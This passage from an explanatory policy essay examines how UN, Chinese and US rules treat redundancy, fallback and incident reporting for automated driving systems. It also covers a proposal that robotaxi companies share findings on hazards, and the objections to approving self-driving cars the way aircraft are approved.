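The UN rules are less specific about redundancy than section 25.1309. The manufacturer has to describe how the ADS responds to failures, "including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions", according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Because the list uses "or", a second steering motor is one acceptable response, and switching off the automated driving may be another. A regulator can reject a weak argument, but unlike the aircraft rule, the UN rules do not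 forbid every dangerous single point of failure.

Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* covers any fault that reduces the system's ability to drive, not just failed computers. This includes faults that trigger no warning light but that a driver would notice, such as (presumably) a loose wheel that wobbles. A driverless car therefore needs another way to detect them.

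After a serious fault, the car falls back to what the regulations call a mitigated risk condition, which is similar to the minimal risk condition. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some systems may first ask a person to take over, while others have to handle the fault without one. According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should end up stationary with its parking brake on, but the regulations do not specify how it reaches that state.

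They also do not define an unsafe place to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE, the engineering society that publishes the scale of automation levels, pointed out in April that manufacturers need not report a car that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. Many of the stops that obstructed traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco might therefore go unreported under this heading.

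A similar gap could affect failed backups. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an August proposal to revise the guidance would have replaced a reportable "failure in an actuator" with a hardware failure that compromises the system's ability to do the whole driving task. If one of two steering motors fails and the other can still steer the car fully, the new wording might not cover it. The proposal also changes the wording on lost redundancy, so the effect depends on how regulators read the two changes together. By comparison, ETOPS relies on airlines reporting every engine shutdown, even if the flight landed without difficulty.

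The drafters are still working on some of these questions. At an October meeting, Britain raised open issues about how to define a mitigated risk condition and what a company must do after one, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Britain also identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no instructions for assessing them.

### China and the United States

China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles is due in July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told the UN forum that the standard builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. That would fit with its steer-by-wire standard, which specifies how many lane changes a car must be able to make on its reserve battery. Exact tests are easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, but a manufacturer may design for the tests and neglect faults they don't cover.

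The United States still has no federal performance standard for an ADS. It voted for the global regulation, but the vote did not make it US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should start its own process to adopt all or part of such a regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so only has to give notice and a reason.

NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and could be extended. Until a binding standard exists, companies can certify their own cars under equipment rules that do not test how well the computer drives. The Zoox exemption and the brake pedal proposal change those rules but do not add such a test. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, usually after the cars are on the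 road.

### Sharing findings between companies

Bauranov, a consultant who has worked on aviation safety with the FAA and NASA, argues that regulators should at least make robotaxi companies learn from each other's failures. NHTSA can order a recall of cars that share a defective design, but it cannot make other companies check for the same dangerous behaviour. Bauranov proposes four changes:

1. NHTSA would create a common set of categories for incidents and hazardous behaviour.
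2. After one company's cars showed a serious hazard, NHTSA could order every operator to test for it and fix it by a deadline.
3. Companies would report near misses, sensor failures, system shutdowns and remote interventions as well as crashes.
4. Independent investigators would publish analyses of the most important incidents.

He also wants a confidential channel for voluntary reports, like the one that has let US pilots report near misses without punishment since 1976.

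Bauranov models the orders on the FAA's airworthiness directives, but his would apply more broadly, to companies with different cars and software. An airworthiness directive normally covers one type of aircraft or component, which many airlines may use. The European directive on the A320's elevator computers, for example, did not require Boeing to test anything.

Self-driving car companies probably share some hazards even when they develop their systems separately. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on some of the same inputs, and Cruise and Waymo cars both kept moving after collisions. Testing for one hazard, such as contact with an object under the car, should cost far less than discovering it on the road.

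Bauranov notes that only a handful of companies would have to take part in an exchange of findings, which makes coordination easier. But he also reports that Waymo provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides. Waymo would contribute most of the findings and receive few in return, so it might share little if the exchange were purely voluntary. Tesla already redacts its incident summaries in the federal database. The core reports would therefore probably have to be compulsory.

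Reports also have to lead to action. Airlines had told Airbus about iced airspeed probes before Air France 447 crashed, but regulators had not required replacements. Of Bauranov's four changes, the wider reporting would help most in studying redundancy. If each report included which part had failed and whether its backup took over, NHTSA could calculate how reliable the backups are. The data Waymo and Tesla have published don't allow that calculation.

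### Objections to approving cars like aircraft

The cost of aircraft-style approval is a serious objection for a small company but a weak one for a large fleet. Suppose a full safety assessment costs $100 million (an invented figure). That would add $100,000 (perhaps 0.1%) to the price of each of 1,000 airliners, $40,000 to each of 2,500 robotaxis (the most that Zoox may deploy in a year), and $100 to each of a million cars. Such approval might therefore protect the largest operators from competition unless regulators phased it in as fleets grew.

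A regulator also needs enough engineers to do the work. Bauranov reports that NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

Large fleets make early approval more valuable, because one mistake can reach thousands of cars before anyone notices. They also gather evidence quickly, so regulators could let a company start with a few hundred cars and expand as its record grows. This would catch fairly common faults, but not a failure that happens once in 100 million hours, for which regulators would still depend on analysis of the design.

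The objection about speed is stronger, at least for software. In 1999 the NTSB recommended that the FAA ensure that future airliners have reliably redundant rudder controls, but the FAA's rule addressing this did not take effect until 2024. Waymo installed its construction-zone update in all its driverless cars within two weeks. If the update had needed months of approval, the cars would have had to avoid freeways or keep the old software.

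But fast updates can also spread new mistakes. The A320 software that Airbus withdrew in 2025 was a safety update. Airlines could replace it within days because regulators had already approved the earlier version, so prior approval does not always slow a repair. For AI software, the Netherlands proposed in October that regulators audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, instead of approving every new model. This would be much quicker, but would rely heavily on the company's own tests.

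Steering motors, brakes and power supplies change far less often than driving software, so the need for quick updates is a poor reason to exempt them from prior approval. They are also easier to analyse. An engineer can trace what happens when a power supply fails, but Japan has warned the UN group that when an AI model does the whole driving task, it can be hard to explain a particular decision or find the cause of an accident.
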